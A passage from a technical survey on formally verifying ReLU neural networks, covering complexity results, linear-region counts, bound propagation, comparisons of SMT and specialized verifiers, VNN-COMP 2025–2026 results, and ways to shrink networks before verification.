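for a very small ε, and x = ½ satisfies this because both terms are 0. The result itself was correct, and the bracket in the formula above is one way to repair the proof. Manino and colleagues use another, x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, to turn 3-SAT formulas into test cases for software verifiers.

Deciding whether a query is satisfiable is therefore NP-complete. Proving a property is coNP-complete, because it means showing that a query has no solution. A list of phases is short evidence that a query is satisfiable, but no known form of evidence is always short for unsatisfiable queries. The proof trees described earlier, for example, can have exponentially many branches.

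### What worst-case hardness means for a trained network

Unless P = NP, no algorithm answers every such query in polynomial time. This limit describes how worst-case solving time grows as networks get larger without bound, and it doesn't set a minimum time for any particular network.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ phase patterns. Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks using only about 1.5 million case splits in total, or an average of about 37,000 per network. The other four networks timed out on the same property even though all 45 have the same layers, so the weights can determine whether a proof finishes.

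Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. Hardness therefore doesn't require an elaborate choice of weights.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. The noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1. Noise might have made verification easy if hard cases depended on precise coincidences between weights, which the randomness of training would also destroy. It does help the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems. A little random noise in the numbers makes those problems easy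 on average, which explains why the method is fast in practice.

The proof again translates 3-SAT into a network with one hidden layer. For a formula with m clauses, the network's highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any truth assignment leaves unsatisfied. By an earlier theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas with u ≥ m/10. The highest output differs by at least m/30 between the two groups, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of at least m/60 on each side. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8) it is smaller than this margin and does not change the answer.

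Soltanalian's theorem only rules out a guarantee that noise makes every network easy. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Finding out whether a particular network is too hard requires computing its bounds, counting the unstable neurons and running some queries.

### Width: how many patterns can occur

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's equation z = 0 describes a flat boundary in the input space: a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three dimensions. The boundaries cut the input space into regions, and every region has one phase pattern. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the largest possible number of regions for one layer of n neurons with d inputs, which follows from a 1975 theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky:

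C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 50 neurons and 3 inputs, this is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876,

compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable phase patterns. Doubling the width to 100 neurons raises the maximum to 166,751, about eight times as many, while the number of conceivable patterns grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰.

The solver starts without a list of the patterns that occur, so it has to rule out the impossible ones, and having few inputs makes this easier too. By Helly's theorem, if a set of linear inequalities in d variables has no solution, then some d + 1 of them contradict each other. With 3 inputs, every impossible pattern therefore contains a conflict between at most four phases or domain bounds. A clause that excludes one combination of four phases rules out one sixteenth of all patterns.

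This advantage disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. The sum then includes every C(n, i) and equals 2ⁿ, so all patterns may occur. The MNIST classifier has 200 neurons and 784 inputs, so the limit is 2²⁰⁰ when every pixel can vary. If only three pixels can vary, the limit falls to 1,333,501. The early steps of the deletion algorithm free only a few features, so they are often much easier than the later ones.

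### Depth: the triangle map

Depth can create many more regions from the same number of neurons. The standard example is the triangle map on the interval from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The function T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying T again makes the output rise and fall once on each half, which gives four straight pieces instead of two. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this construction to show that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

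Ten applications take ten layers of two neurons each and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. If the same 20 neurons were in one layer, each could bend the graph at only one point, so there would be at most 21 pieces.

In the deep version, the first neuron of each layer is always active because its input lies between 0 and 1. The second is unstable, since it is active only when that input exceeds ½. Each of the 1,024 phase patterns of the ten unstable neurons occurs for some input, so the solver cannot rule out any of them as impossible.

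Even so, some queries about this network are easy. Suppose a solver has to prove that the output always stays between 0 and 1. If a layer's input y is in this range, its output is 2y or 2 − 2y, depending on the phase of the second neuron, and either way it stays in the range. A solver that proves this one layer at a time needs 20 cases, whereas one that first fixes all the phases needs 1,024. A proof can therefore need fewer cases than the network has regions.

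*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. However, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one if there are more inputs than neurons. For example, with 784 input pixels, a single layer of 700 neurons could produce more regions than fourteen layers of 50.

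Most networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that in randomly initialized networks, the number of regions along a line is roughly proportional to the total number of neurons, rather than growing exponentially with depth. When weights do produce nearly the maximum number, a small random change to them removes most of the regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of patterns typically stays small throughout training. In a two-input example from *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a random network with two layers of 10 neurons has 114 regions, and one with five layers of 5 has 110.

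Noise therefore tends to destroy the many pieces of the triangle network, but Soltanalian's networks remain hard. These networks have only one hidden layer, and their difficulty comes from a growing number of inputs. A layer can have few regions along each line but very many in total. With 50 neurons, a line crosses at most 51 regions, while three-dimensional space can contain 20,876.

In the worst case, though, depth alone can make the problem hard. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. They translate 3-SAT into this problem by storing the truth values as base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Successive layers read the digits one by one and keep track of the clauses. Because the input can be any real number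 in its range, the network also computes an error that is 0 only near a valid sequence of digits. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the output has few pieces and can only rise or only fall as the input increases. The cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open.

A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each has on the order of n^(kd) regions. Listing them all takes polynomial time when d and k are fixed, but the exponent soon makes this impractical as d or k grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is the widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

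### How bounds loosen with depth

Depth also makes interval arithmetic less precise, and this can happen even if the network has few regions. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that each layer starts from the overly wide bounds of the one before, so the errors accumulate.

The triangle map shows how fast the error can grow. In the first layer, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − ½) in [0, ½]. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, although no single x produces both. This gives a lower bound of 2·0 − 4·½ = −2 and an upper bound of 2·1 − 4·0 = 2. Repeating the calculation gives:

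| Applications of T | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−6, 4] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [−14, 8] |
| 10 | [0, 1] | [−2046, 1024] |

After k applications, the computed range is [2 − 2ᵏ⁺¹, 2ᵏ]. From the second layer on, the first neuron also appears unstable because the computed bounds on its input include negative values. The solver then treats 19 neurons as able to be in either phase, although only ten can be.

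Linear programming avoids the problem here. Suppose a layer's input y lies in [0, 1]. The triangular relaxation of a₂ = ReLU(y − ½) is then a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ y − ½ and a₂ ≤ y/2. The last inequality means the layer's output, 2y − 4a₂, is at least 0. The first two mean it is at most 2y and at most 2 − 2y, and for any y in [0, 1] at least one of these limits is at most 1. The computed range is therefore exactly [0, 1] for this layer and every later one. Linear programming is rarely this precise, but the example shows that the loosening comes partly from the method of computing bounds.

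*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds can widen exponentially with the number of layers even in purely linear networks, which have no ReLUs, while the true range stays the same. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Suppose each layer rotates a square by 45 degrees. Interval arithmetic encloses the rotated square in an upright box √2 times as wide as the original, and the next layer rotates the whole box. After eight layers, the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

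For the two MNIST classifiers, if every pixel can vary independently by a small amount, interval bounds are exact only in the first hidden layer. That layer contains all 200 neurons of the shallow network but only 50 of the 700 in the deep one. The deep network therefore probably has more neurons that appear unstable but are not, as well as more neurons overall.

### Measurements with general-purpose solvers

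Making a network wider or deeper usually also adds ReLU neurons and weights, so a longer solving time can have several causes. Most published experiments can separate only some of them.

In the 2017 comparison described at the start, Katz and colleagues used two of the ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They ran eight queries, each limited to four hours, to check whether a particular output could reach a given value. They tested the MILP solver Gurobi as well as the SMT solvers.

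| Solver | Queries solved | Times in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. The comparison cannot separate these two causes because all four SMT solvers have both. Gurobi's results are more informative because it uses rounded arithmetic. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could solve a query without case splits and timed out whenever it needed them. The experiment does not measure the effect of width or depth, since all the networks have the same shape. It also leaves out how long it takes to prove a query unsatisfiable, because all eight queries are satisfiable. The solver versions are almost a decade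 old.

Another experiment in the same paper isolates the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether one ACAS Xu network gives the same advisory for all inputs within a distance δ of a chosen point. For three of the five points, the property held at every distance they tried:

| δ | Time, point 2 | Time, point 3 | Time, point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 s | 1 s | 6 s |
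| 0.025 | 57 s | 53 s | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 285 s | 99 s | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 1,167 s | 436 s | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 5,880 s | 863 s | 14,560 s |

Every row has the same network, number of ReLU neurons and formula length. Making the region ten times as wide still multiplied the solving time by at least several hundred at each point, and by more than 2,000 at point 5. A wider region generally leaves more neurons unstable.

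*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) reports a more recent test of Z3. It encodes ten small Fourier neural operators, networks that predict how a quantity such as the concentration of a chemical changes across a grid of points. These networks use Fourier transforms to combine values from the whole grid. With a fixed grid and fixed weights, this step is linear, so linear real arithmetic can express it exactly. However, the formula is dense, with on the order of N²H² terms per layer, where N is the number of grid points and H is the number of values at each point. With H = 2, a layer needs 256 terms for 8 grid points and 4,096 for 32. In a realistic network with N = 128 and H = 32, it would need almost 17 million.

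The ten networks had 85 to 117 parameters. Six had one layer and no ReLU, and four had two layers with ReLUs between them. Baheri and Laguna Peralta asked whether the total mass could increase by more than 0.05 and whether a concentration could become negative.

| Networks | Query | Proved impossible | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without ReLUs | Mass increases | 0 | 6 | 0 |
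| Six without ReLUs | Negative value | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Four with ReLUs | Mass increases | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Four with ReLUs | Negative value | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Depth and ReLUs appear together in these networks, so comparing the two groups cannot separate their effects. Comparing the two queries is more informative because both use the same network constraints. Z3 found mass violations in all four ReLU networks, with a longest reported time of 1.8 seconds, but timed out on three of them when the query was about negative values. The number of network constraints alone therefore can't explain the difference.

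In the three timeouts, Z3 failed to find counterexamples that exist. A simple gradient-based search found negative values in all four ReLU networks, the smallest of which have only 16 ReLU neurons and so at most 65,536 phase patterns. Baheri and Laguna Peralta instead describe the timeouts as proofs that did not finish.

The two successful proofs hint at how formula size affects solving time without any ReLU. One took 0.1 seconds with 8 grid points, and the other 2.3 seconds with 16. Doubling the grid quadruples the number of terms, but it also doubles the number of places where a negative value could occur, and two networks are too few to establish a trend. In all ten networks, only the last layer was fitted to data and the hidden layers had random weights, so fully trained networks may behave differently.

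Manino and colleagues varied width more systematically in their tests of software verifiers. One group of networks has two hidden layers, each with 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 neurons, and 18 verification tasks per width. ESBMC, which translates C code into formulas for an SMT solver, solved 10 of the 18 tasks at width 4 but only 6 of the 90 at larger widths, and in all 6 the property was violated. Depth is constant in this group, so it cannot explain the decline. But greater width adds both ReLU neurons and weights, and each weight creates more work for the solver because the formulas include floating-point rounding. The same benchmark includes networks with one to four hidden layers, but ESBMC solved only 6 of those 96 tasks, too few to measure the effect of depth.

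Experiments with mixed-integer solvers have similar limits. Carvalho and colleagues varied the width of networks with one and two hidden layers, but mainly to compare two encodings. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) tested a standard mixed-integer encoding on a series of networks that became both deeper and wider. The encoding failed on every network larger than 6 layers of 128 neurons, either running out of memory or reaching the 300-second time limit. Running out of memory suggests that the formula was too large, whereas a timeout may come from either its size or the number of phase patterns.

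## Choosing a solver

The same query can go to a general SMT solver or to a verifier designed for neural networks. Specialized verifiers handle much larger networks because they use facts about neurons that aren't built into a general solver. But they support fewer kinds of query, and most don't produce a checkable proof that a property holds.

### What a built-in ReLU makes possible

A general solver treats each ReLU like any other disjunction. A solver with a built-in ReLU constraint can do more before it chooses a phase. It can pass bounds through the neuron in both directions. For example, z ≤ 0.4 implies a ≤ 0.4, and a ≥ 0.5 implies z ≥ 0.5. It can add the triangular relaxation automatically. It can also leave the phase open, find values that satisfy the linear constraints, and check whether they also satisfy the ReLU.

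### Reluplex

Reluplex mainly works by leaving phases undecided. The ordinary simplex procedure lets variables violate their bounds temporarily and corrects them one at a time. Katz and colleagues extend this to neurons by also letting the pair (z, a) temporarily violate a = max(z, 0). In each round, Reluplex picks a variable that is out of bounds or a pair that violates its ReLU, and corrects it. It can repair a pair by setting a to max(z, 0) or, if a is not negative, by setting z to a.

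Their example network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- z₁ = x and z₂ = −x
- y = a₁ − a₂

The output always equals the input. Suppose the query asks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0:

| Step | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
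| Raise y through a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ should be 0 |
| Raise z₁ through x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

To raise y, the procedure must raise a₁, because a₂ can't go below 0. Raising a₁ satisfies every linear constraint but violates the first neuron's ReLU. Setting a₁ back to 0 would push y out of bounds again, so the useful repair is to raise z₁ to 0.5, which also changes x and z₂. The second neuron's values still satisfy its ReLU, so Reluplex returns "sat" without choosing a phase for either neuron.

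Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. If x is at most 0.4, raising z₁ to 0.5 pushes x above its bound. Lowering x again violates the ReLU constraint, and lowering a₁ to fix that takes y below 0.5. When one neuron has been repaired more than a set number of times, Reluplex splits on that neuron's phase. If the first neuron is active, a₁ = x, so y is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, a₁ = 0, so y is at most 0. Both cases contradict y ≥ 0.5, so Reluplex returns "unsat".

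Bounds can make even this split unnecessary. The bound x ≤ 0.4 implies that a₁ ≤ 0.4 and therefore that y ≤ 0.4. Reluplex derives such bounds during the search. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in their experiments, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

Reluplex is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that with enough time and exact arithmetic it always reaches the right answer, but the program itself uses floating-point numbers. Its successor Marabou, released in 2019, also supports other piecewise linear functions, and one version produces proofs.

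### Planet

Ehlers's Planet uses a SAT solver to direct the search. It creates a Boolean variable for each phase of each neuron, and the SAT solver chooses phases and learns clauses as usual. Before each new choice, a linear programming solver checks a relaxed version of the whole network. This linear program encodes neurons with a chosen phase exactly and relaxes each of the others to a triangle.

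If the linear program has no solution, the current phase choices cannot lead to a counterexample, and the SAT solver learns a clause that excludes them. Once every phase is fixed, the linear program describes the network exactly, so any solution is a counterexample. Planet is therefore complete for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, apart from rounding errors.

Planet keeps its clauses short by allowing each phase constraint to be violated for a penalty and minimizing the total penalty. It then makes the constraint with the largest violation strict and solves again, repeating these two steps until the problem has no solution. At that point the strict constraints contradict each other, so the clause needs to include only their phases.

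Planet also infers some phases without linear programming. Suppose a max-pooling neuron takes the larger of r₁, between 0 and 1.5, and r₂, between 0.1 and 2. If the SAT solver makes the neuron that outputs r₁ inactive, r₁ is 0, so the maximum must be r₂, which is at least 0.1. Such inferences take time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program.

### NeuralSAT and PICID

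NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, keeps the DPLL(T) design, but its theory solver uses an over-approximation of the network instead of exact linear arithmetic. The over-approximation bounds the outputs under the phases chosen so far. If these bounds rule out a violation, the SAT part records a conflict and continues the search.

PICID, which Isac and colleagues built by connecting Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, learns clauses from proofs. When Marabou finds a contradiction, it already has a list of Farkas multipliers, which identify the bounds that the contradiction depends on. PICID traces each of these bounds back to the phase choices behind it and includes only those choices in the clause.

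For example, a network has three inputs between 0 and 1, with z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = 2x₂ + x₃ and y = a₂ − a₁, and the query is whether y can be −2 or less. If the solver makes the second neuron active and then the first, a₁ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Since a₂ is at least 0, y is at least −1, which contradicts the query. The proof depends on the phase of the first neuron but not on that of the second, because a₂ ≥ 0 holds in both phases. The clause from the proof, "the first neuron is not active", therefore excludes two of the four phase patterns, whereas a clause listing both of the solver's choices would exclude only one.

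Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou on four sets of queries, with a limit of 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and the digits and 30 minutes for the others:

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 127 | 137 | 155 |
| Control certificates | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 786 | 866 | 895 |
| Digit classifiers | 540 | 200 | 234 | 269 |

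On "unsat" queries that all the methods solved, PICID on one core was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The results for "sat" queries were mixed. On the digit classifiers, single-core PICID found 25 counterexamples and Marabou found 35.

NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, and much faster, but its proofs are harder to use. It produced proofs for 80 of its 135 "unsat" answers. Its checker, which calls a MILP solver that computes with rounded numbers, confirmed 58 of them within the time and memory limits. PICID on 16 cores produced a proof for each of its 110 "unsat" answers, and an independent checker with exact arithmetic fully confirmed 98. In a preliminary test, the general SMT solver cvc5 didn't solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

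### Branch and bound on a GPU

The fastest verifiers mostly use bound propagation instead of linear programming. This method bounds each unstable ReLU with one line below and one above, then substitutes these lines backward from the output to the inputs. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the output. Its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to compute, since each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative. The calculation consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many subproblems together.

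Consider the network from the Reluplex example again, now with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the claim is that y stays above −1.1. Both neurons are unstable. A lower bound on y = a₁ − a₂ needs a line below a₁ and a line above a₂. The upper edge of the triangle gives a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. For a₁, any line a₁ ≥ αz₁ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Therefore

y ≥ αx − (1 − x)/2 = (α + ½)x − ½.

The minimum is at x = −1 and equals −1 − α. The bound is −1 when α = 0, which proves the claim, but −2 when α = 1, which is too loose to prove it. The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses a slope α for each unstable neuron by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the slopes in the direction that improves the bound.

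Some claims can't be proved this way with any slopes. Suppose the claim is that y is never more than 0.1 below x. It is true because y = x, but the same lines give only

y − x ≥ (α − ½)x − ½,

and the best choice, α = ½, gives a bound of −½. The verifier then has to branch, and splitting both neurons gives four subproblems. If both are active, a₁ = x and a₂ = −x, so y − x = x. Over the whole box the minimum of x is −1, which is worse than before. But the first neuron is active only when x ≥ 0, and the minimum over the box ignores this condition. On this branch, subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 can only make the expression smaller, so

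y − x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

With β = 1 the bound is 0, which proves the claim on this branch. If both neurons are inactive, the same method works with the condition x ≤ 0. In the two mixed cases, y − x equals 0. The β's are multipliers for the phase conditions, much like those in Farkas' lemma.

Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a bound for each subproblem, drops the subproblem if the bound proves the property there, and splits it otherwise. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input region often works better than splitting phases. α,β-CROWN can split either way, and it also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. A newer technique, described by its developers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), removes parts of a subproblem's region that are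 already proved. It more than halved the total running time on one family of control problems.

α,β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks because splitting every unstable neuron leaves only linear problems. For sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and attention, it splits and tightens over-approximations, which may never settle a query.

The solvers differ in what they accept and what they return:

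| Solver | Complete for | Returns besides "sat" or "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| General SMT solver | Any formula in linear real arithmetic | Counterexample; in many solvers a proof or an unsat core, in some an interpolant |
| Reluplex | ReLU | Counterexample |
| Marabou | Piecewise linear functions | Counterexample, proof for ReLU networks |
| Planet | ReLU and max-pooling | Counterexample |
| NeuralSAT | ReLU | Counterexample, proof in its own format |
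| PICID | ReLU | Counterexample, proof in a standard SMT format |
| α,β-CROWN | ReLU | Counterexample |

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, up from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. None was a general SMT solver. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, most with a time limit of a few minutes or less. A tool could score up to 100 points per benchmark, and a wrong answer cost as much as 15 correct ones earned. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top six:

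| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Queries solved | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck was new. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. PyRAT and CORA enclose the possible values of each layer in zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can track how neurons depend on each other.

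The penalty totals don't distinguish wrong answers from those that only lack a valid counterexample. Most of NeuralSAT's penalties came from the sentence classifiers, where it solved 89% of the queries but scored nothing.

The table below shows a few benchmarks, with the shares solved by the winner and by PyRAT:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10% |
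| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 97% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% | 55% |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83% |

α,β-CROWN left 209 queries in the main track without a correct answer. Of these, 77 were about the vision transformers, and another 113 were about four other sets of image classifiers. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This result needs caution, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reports "unsat" would rarely be caught there. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

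For binarized networks that recognize traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

### Network size and difficulty

The number of parameters predicts poorly how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 queries. Some of these queries allow only one pixel to change, which can leave most neurons stable even in a huge network. The tools also had about 20 minutes per query for VGG-16 and only 100 seconds for the transformers. The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, but PyRAT solved 8 of its 80 queries and NNV solved 9.

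The same network can also be easy or hard depending on the question. Ehlers used Planet to look for images that a small digit classifier recognizes very strongly as a 2, meaning that the output for 2 exceeds every other output by at least δ:

| δ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Found an image | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | Found an image | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | No answer | Stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | Proved that no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

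The hardest query lies between those with many solutions and those that are clearly impossible. Ehlers saw a similar pattern when testing whether noise could make a network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4. Planet ruled this out in under two minutes for changes of up to 8% per pixel, but timed out after four hours at 12%.

How a network was trained also affects how hard it is to verify. A benchmark from RWTH Aachen University includes two networks with the same convolutional design, one trained to resist changes of 2/255 per pixel in small photographs and the other 8/255. In the benchmark's tests, which used the change each network was trained to resist, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of 10,000 queries for the first network and 1.3% for the second. The second was probably easier to verify because its training left fewer unstable neurons, but it was also less accurate, at 57% compared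 with 84%.

A method that takes little compute is therefore worth trying before deciding that a network is too large. The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries bound propagation without branching. It solved 46% of the main track's queries, including 149 of 150 about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters.

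### Which solver for which question

A general SMT solver is a good choice for networks with a few dozen neurons, and for somewhat larger ones if the query leaves few neurons unstable. It is also the better choice for questions with unusual elements, such as rules that link features ("if the patient has never smoked, the number of cigarettes per day is 0"), features that must be whole numbers, unknown biases, or other program logic combined with the network. The direct encoding can include all of these in one formula.

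For larger networks, a specialized verifier is usually the only practical option. It works best on standard properties, where each input has its own range and the condition on the outputs is linear, such as "the class stays the same". Specialized verifiers are starting to support other properties. Two of the 2026 benchmarks about ACAS Xu required version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which allows several networks in one query. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of these queries, but most other tools solved none.

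Bound propagation with branch and bound is the first choice for speed. PICID is slower, but it suits results that someone else has to check because it provides a proof in a standard format. PICID requires a network that uses only ReLUs and has at most several hundred neurons.

For explanations, the choice of solver depends on the explanation method. The deletion algorithm needs only a "sat" or "unsat" result for each set of fixed features, so a specialized verifier can answer its queries, as Marabou does for VeriX. In practice, Craig interpolation requires a general SMT solver and a network small enough for that solver to handle.

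## Encoding less than the whole network

When the direct encoding is too hard for a solver, a formula with fewer neurons or fewer open phases may still answer the question. What happens to the guarantee depends on what the formula leaves out:

| Change to the formula | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Remove neurons proved stable | None, for the region on which they are stable |
| Suggest which phases the solver should try first | None |
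| Fix neurons to their phases at one input | Proofs cover only inputs with the same phases at those neurons |
| Merge neurons and bound the error | "Unsat" still holds for the network, but "sat" needs checking |
| Remove neurons that are almost stable | Proofs apply only to the altered network |
| Encode only some first-layer neurons | No proof about the class |

### Removing stable and redundant neurons

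A stable neuron needs no case split and can also be removed from the network. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find neurons that are stable on the whole input domain, and removed them without changing the output.

In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) find stable neurons by bound propagation instead, which takes a few seconds at most. They delete the inactive ones. The active ones together contribute a linear function of the previous layer. In one example, three active neurons contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the other, so two new neurons can replace the three. With inputs between −1 and 1, the first expression can fall to −1, so they add 1 to keep the new neuron active and subtract 1 in the output layer. An SMT formula doesn't need these replacement neurons,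 because the equation for an output can refer to the inputs directly.

On twelve image classifiers with 1,536 to 286,820 ReLU neurons, the reduced networks were on average 10.6 times smaller. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on the reduced networks and proved 346 of 359 properties, compared with 335 on the originals. The speedup is much smaller than the reduction, probably because the removed neurons never needed case splits.

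A reduced network matches the original only on the region where the bounds hold, and computing an explanation involves many regions. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the interval arithmetic at each step of the deletion algorithm. If the new bounds prove the class, the step needs no solver call. Otherwise, the method removes the 0/1 variables of neurons that the bounds show to be stable. In the three-input network, for example, interval arithmetic alone shows that x₂ can stay free when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The method reduced explanation times by up to 89%, and the explanations are still correct and minimal.

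*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) makes more neurons stable by cutting a feature's domain in half and simplifying the network separately for each half. With x₃ = 3, for example, the second neuron of the small network is unstable, but it is always inactive in the slice where x₂ ≤ 2. A feature can stay free only if the query is unsatisfiable in every slice. Using up to three slices saved about 40% of the time on some datasets with deeper networks. On small networks, the extra queries often took more time than the simplification saved.

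A verifier can also exploit this during its search, because each neuron phase it fixes restricts the inputs and may make other neurons stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses this effect while still verifying the original network.

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) go further and remove neurons that are only almost stable. They run sample inputs through the network to find neurons that are nearly always in one phase, then shift the biases of these neurons to treat them as stable. They also merge neurons whose phases are highly correlated. In a chemical process design problem, this cut the solving time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. The method is useful for optimization but not for proofs, because a property of the altered network may not hold for the original.

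### Guiding the solver

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al., September 2026) takes its phases from the sample, the input to be explained. The method needs only one query, which fixes every feature to its value in the sample and asserts a different class. Craig interpolation turns the proof that this query is unsatisfiable into a formula over the features.

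When every input is fixed, each neuron has only one possible phase. But the direct encoding does not make the solver work from the first layer to the last, so the solver may choose phases near the output first and spend its time refuting wrong choices.

Guiding gives the solver a list of preferred phases in the order of the layers. At (1, 1, 3), z₁ is 5 and z₂ is −3, so the solver should first try z₁ > 0 and then z₂ ≤ 0. In the general form of the method, each preference gets its own Boolean variable:

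```
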